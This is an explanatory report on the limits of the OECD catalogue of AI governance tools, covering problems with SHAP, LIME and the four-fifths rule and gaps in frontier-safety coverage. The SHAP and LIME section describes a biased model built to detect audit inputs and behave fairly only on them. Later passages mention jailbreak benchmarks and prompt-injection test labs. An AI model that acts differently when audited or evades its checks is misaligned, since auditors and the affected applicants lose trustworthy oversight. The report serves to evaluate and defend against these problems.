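ISACA, a professional association for fields such as IT audit and security, made a stronger claim than Holistic AI, saying that the listing "attests to the recognition" of its Digital Trust Ecosystem Framework as an effective tool for trustworthy AI. The OECD's disclosures rule out that reading. ISACA also cited the framework's inclusion in the UK Portfolio as a sign of its leadership, but the UK government attaches a similar warning to its case studies, so neither listing is an independent judgement that the framework works.

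A catalogue listing may not be an independent description of the tool. The OECD's entry for the *Holistic AI Open Source Library* calls it "an open-source tool to assess and improve the trustworthiness of AI systems". Holistic AI used the same words in its 2023 announcement, and the next sentence is also nearly identical. A buyer who compared the two would find that they agreed, most likely because the company wrote both.

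## How far a listing can be relied on, including for frontier-model safety

A popular, well-documented method can be wrong for the job, and a buyer without technical knowledge would find this harder to notice than promotional wording. In 2023 two researchers looked for this problem in official AI tools and found examples in the OECD catalogue.

### The World Privacy Forum study

In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They examined more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and left out companies' own tools. Eighteen items, including the OECD catalogue, fully met their definition of a governance tool, which covers anything that helps map, measure or manage AI risks, from a questionnaire to software.

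The researchers also read studies from 2017 to 2023 on measures of fairness and explainability, and interviewed experts. They singled out three measures as problematic: the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and software versions of the US four-fifths rule, which compares how often employers select people from different groups. Seven of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of these measures.

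Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat. An off-label use may still work, but it needs new evidence.

The 38% figure is easy to misread because the seven cases behind it vary a great deal. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes". Among the seven, Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP, whereas Chile's procurement terms only mention LIME as an option. The count also includes guidance from Singapore's financial regulator, although the regulator warns in one document that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". The whole OECD catalogue counts as a single tool, and almost any large collection would include SHAP.

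Kaye and Dixon mention at least 12 catalogue items in their main findings but name 15 in an appendix. The lower figure seems to cover only SHAP, LIME and related methods, and the appendix adds three fairness toolkits: Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. Fifteen entries are a small part of a catalogue that had 938 tools by July 2025. However, Kaye and Dixon looked for only three measures, so their study doesn't show how many other entries have similar problems.

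Some of the 15 are also weaker examples than others. Kaye and Dixon, for example, trace the four-fifths rule to the documentation of a single algorithm in AI Fairness 360, a large toolkit. Data Shapley estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance, so criticism of SHAP as an explanation of individual predictions does not automatically apply to it.

Kaye belonged to the AI risk and accountability group in the OECD's network of experts, and Dixon belonged to several of the network's groups. Dixon had also helped write the OECD AI Principles and, according to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, helped create the catalogue. Both were therefore criticising a project they knew well and wanted to improve, and they urged the OECD to lead the work on better standards for such catalogues.

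### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process disadvantages the group.

Here are two hypothetical models that approve or reject applicants:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
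|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | Fails |
| Model 2 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.84 | Passes |

Both models have the same 15-point gap between groups, but only Model 1 fails. The result looks even stranger in terms of rejection rates. Model 1 rejects 55% of group B and 40% of group A, so group B's rejection rate is about 1.4 times as high. Model 2 passes even though it rejects 20% of group B and 5% of group A, which makes group B's rate four times as high.

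Neither the gap nor the ratio is the correct measure in every case. The AI Bias Auditing Tool, one of the candidates for the AI tutor, calculates the gap, so it would give both models the same result. A user who chose a tool with a four-fifths test would conclude that only one of the models was acceptable.

The 1978 guidelines leave room for judgement, so a smaller difference can sometimes count as adverse impact and a larger one sometimes does not. Small samples are one reason for caution. If three of five men and two of five women pass a test, the ratio is 0.67, but one different result could have made the rates equal. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as "a check" and warned employers against relying on it alone.

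Much of that judgement disappears when a developer turns the rule into a fixed threshold in code. The threshold also has no special meaning for a bank in Singapore or a school in France. Similarly, according to the OECD site's summary of one report in the catalogue, tools for auditing recruitment AI are "often inadequate in ensuring compliance with UK Equality Law".

### SHAP and LIME

A small example shows how SHAP divides a prediction among input features. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average score of 0.50. For one applicant, knowing only the income raises the expected score to 0.70, knowing only the postcode raises it to 0.60, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. SHAP averages what each feature adds over the possible orders in which the features could arrive:

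$$\text{income} = \frac{(0.70 - 0.50) + (0.90 - 0.60)}{2} = 0.25$$

$$\text{postcode} = \frac{(0.60 - 0.50) + (0.90 - 0.70)}{2} = 0.15$$

The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. This property is useful, but it can make the explanation look more definite than it is.

A feature's SHAP value depends on which other features the developer includes. If the developer adds the applicant's district, and it carries exactly the same information as the postcode, SHAP splits the credit between them. The postcode's contribution falls from 0.15 to about 0.07, even if the model's predictions have not changed. An auditor who looked at each feature separately could then underestimate how much the model relies on where people live.

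Users also misread the numbers. The 0.25 for income does not mean the applicant's score would rise by 0.25 if they earned more. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values represented. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real data. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the original model scores applicants similar to this one and may be wrong for others.

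Because LIME chooses the altered versions at random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same decision. Using the same random numbers each time makes the explanation repeatable but no more reliable. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, 2021) proposed measuring how similar a method's explanations are across repeated runs on the same case. A user can do a basic version of this check by running LIME 20 times with different random numbers and seeing whether the same features rank highest.

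A dishonest developer can also exploit the altered inputs that SHAP and LIME use to test a model. Kaye and Dixon cite an attack on both methods in which researchers built a biased model that detected these artificial inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them. An outside auditor should therefore be careful about using SHAP or LIME as the main evidence that a vendor's model is fair.

A developer can still use these methods to find mistakes in a model, such as heavy reliance on a feature that should not matter, and then confirm the problem in another way. Their output is much weaker as the official reason for refusing somebody a loan. Kaye and Dixon cite research recommending that high-stakes decisions use a model people can understand directly, where possible.

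### The OECD's response

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. It was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool, and was open to feedback and to adversarial testing of methods such as SHAP and LIME.

Dixon told VentureBeat at the time that a concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months. Two years later, the entries she had criticised showed little sign of improvement. At least five of the 15 were still in the catalogue between December 2025 and February 2026: SHAP, LIME, Data Shapley, Aequitas and AI Fairness 360. The entries for Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 had no warning about the four-fifths rule and no use cases.

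The entries for the explanation methods SHAP and LIME had no warnings either. The OECD had rewritten its description of SHAP since April 2024, but it calls the method "theoretically sound" in the new version and leaves out the practical problems. It says LIME can "accurately capture the decision-making process" of a model around a specific case and helps people trust decisions in healthcare, finance and law, where a misleading explanation could do the most harm.

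The only way to report a problem on either page was the usual link for suggesting changes. Both pages showed identical figures for two different methods: 18,717 citations, 11,500 GitHub stars and 1,800 forks. At least one set is almost certainly wrong. The one-line description in the OECD's *mlr* entry is about LIME instead. Errors like these suggest that automatically collected information is not reviewed very thoroughly.

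### Better records or better testing

Kaye and Dixon proposed adding several fields to the OECD's 2021 framework, which its creators acknowledged does not assess quality. Four of the additions would be especially useful to someone choosing a tool. Here is how the developer of FairShortlist, the fictional hiring package, might complete them:

| Proposed field | Answer for FairShortlist |
|---|---|
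| Context of use | Comparing shortlisting rates in hiring. Not suitable for lending or as a legal test. |
| Evidence of validity | One pilot with an employer. No independent comparison with a manual audit. |
| Data policy | Runs on the user's computer and sends no applicant data to the developer. |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer sells consulting to employers that use the package. |

The second answer is unflattering, so it would show a buyer at once that the package needs a careful trial. The conflict-of-interest field addresses a problem Kaye raised when she told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that companies should not be "grading their own homework".

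The researchers also wanted tool makers and catalogue hosts to adopt a quality cycle from ISO 9001, the international quality management standard. For FairShortlist, this would mean deciding what counts as good performance, testing the package on varied hiring data, asking outsiders to review the test, publishing the results, and then repeating the cycle.

The OECD could make a strong argument that it built the catalogue to help people find and compare tools, and that testing every entry would be slow and expensive. If a basic test took one specialist two weeks, testing 938 tools would take that person about 40 years, and many results would be out of date after the next software release. The OECD would also need experts in everything from Korean law to language models. A catalogue limited to tested tools would probably be much smaller and leave out most new methods.

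The argument is a much weaker objection to keeping better records. Submitters already tell the OECD how they are related to a tool, so publishing that answer would take very little work. Adding a field for evidence of validity would also take little work, since "none yet" is an acceptable answer. Makers could exaggerate, but a specific claim is easier to check than a general promise.

Warnings are a harder case because if the OECD added them to a few well-known methods, users might assume that entries without one were safe. The OECD would also have to decide which criticisms were serious enough to include, and vendors would dispute some of its decisions. Even so, SHAP and LIME are so widely used, and their problems so well documented, that a one-sentence warning on each method's page would be worth the trouble. Warnings also matter because, as Kaye told Hendrix, governments look to the OECD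 for guidance, whatever its disclaimer says.

### Frontier-model safety in the catalogue

Developers of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, need to know whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it might deceive people or escape their control. These are the main safety questions for such a model, and they go beyond fairness and explainability.

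The catalogue has some entries relevant to frontier-model safety. The OECD's *Inspect* describes open-source software that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created for evaluating language models. The software can test AI agents and run untrusted code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage the code can do. The OECD's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* covers a process for identifying risks, measuring them against thresholds, reducing them and assigning responsibility. It recommends doing much of this work before the final training run. Neither entry had a use case.

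These tools do different jobs, and each leaves important work to the user:

| Entry | What it provides | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Software for running evaluations | Suitable tasks and a way to interpret the results |
| A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | A process for managing risk | Tests and thresholds for the particular model |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | Known jailbreak techniques across 11 hazard categories | Evidence of how much the model's answers would help an attacker |
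| Indirect Prompt Injection Lab | Five attacks on a mock support agent, with and without defences | Tests on the agent the organisation will actually use |

A jailbreak test measures something different from a test for dangerous capabilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, recommends asking what risk a model adds compared with the tools an attacker already has. A model that gives forbidden answers anyone could find in a textbook would do badly on a jailbreak benchmark but add little risk. A model might also resist every known jailbreak and still have a dangerous ability that a new attack could unlock.

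To test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a developer could use Inspect to run it on hacking tasks in a sandbox. The developer would also need results for people working without the model, and would have to set a threshold in advance for adding safeguards or stopping. The risk management framework could help with the threshold. Finding both entries would save the developer some time, but it would still have to do most of the work itself.

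As of 19 November 2026, five of the 20 newest tools in the OECD catalogue were mainly about jailbreaks or the security of AI agents, and none was mainly about dangerous capabilities or deception. The five include a list of 30 checks for agent applications and a protocol for adding safeguards to agents.

Amazon Nova Premier, a stranger entry in the August list, is itself an AI model. The OECD says that Amazon evaluated the model under its own frontier safety framework, but does not explain why this makes the model a tool. Another developer could learn from Amazon's evaluation method if Amazon published enough detail, but being listed in the catalogue does not show that the model is safe.

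The two lists show what the OECD has added recently, but they are poor evidence about the catalogue as a whole. Together they contain 40 tools, about 4% of the July 2025 total, and they include neither Inspect nor the risk management framework. To measure how much of the catalogue covers frontier safety, someone would have to search all the entries for terms such as "deception", "loss of control" and "safety case", and read the results. Searching by tag would not be enough, because many entries have missing or doubtful labels.

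The published criticism does not settle the matter either. Kaye and Dixon's case studies concern fairness and explainability. Papademas and colleagues found few tools for digital security, but they did not count tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The case for other channels

The catalogue should perhaps not be the main source on frontier safety. On its *AI Risk & Accountability* page, the OECD presents it as one of several services, alongside a monitor of AI incidents and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD says the framework is intended to make these organisations' measures for reducing risk more transparent and easier to compare.

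Some of this information fits better in a report than in a catalogue entry. The results of a dangerous-capability test apply to one version of a model with particular safeguards, so they belong in the developer's report on that model. Some test materials should also stay private, because detailed questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and a model that had seen the questions in training could get a misleading score.

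But the Hiroshima reports are voluntary and unverified. Readers who see a test named in a report also need somewhere to look up what it measures. Smaller developers and public evaluators need software they can use themselves, and some of it can be public, as Inspect is. Results probably belong in the reports, and reusable methods in the catalogue. Version 2.0 of the framework makes this easier because it has fields for catalogue entries.

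Even with better links between the two, the underlying problem of measurement would remain. The OECD's June 2025 blog post *From PISA to AI* asks whether a score of 0.893 on a well-known benchmark means that a model is ready for use throughout the economy, and answers that "no one really knows". If experts cannot tell what a high score means in practice, they can infer even less from a benchmark's listing in the catalogue.

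The limits of a listing matter most in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could cite the catalogue to identify the software it used, but a reviewer would still need to see the tasks, the results, the reasons for the chosen threshold, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. For a high-risk model, the reviewer should also ask whether anyone outside the company has repeated the tests.
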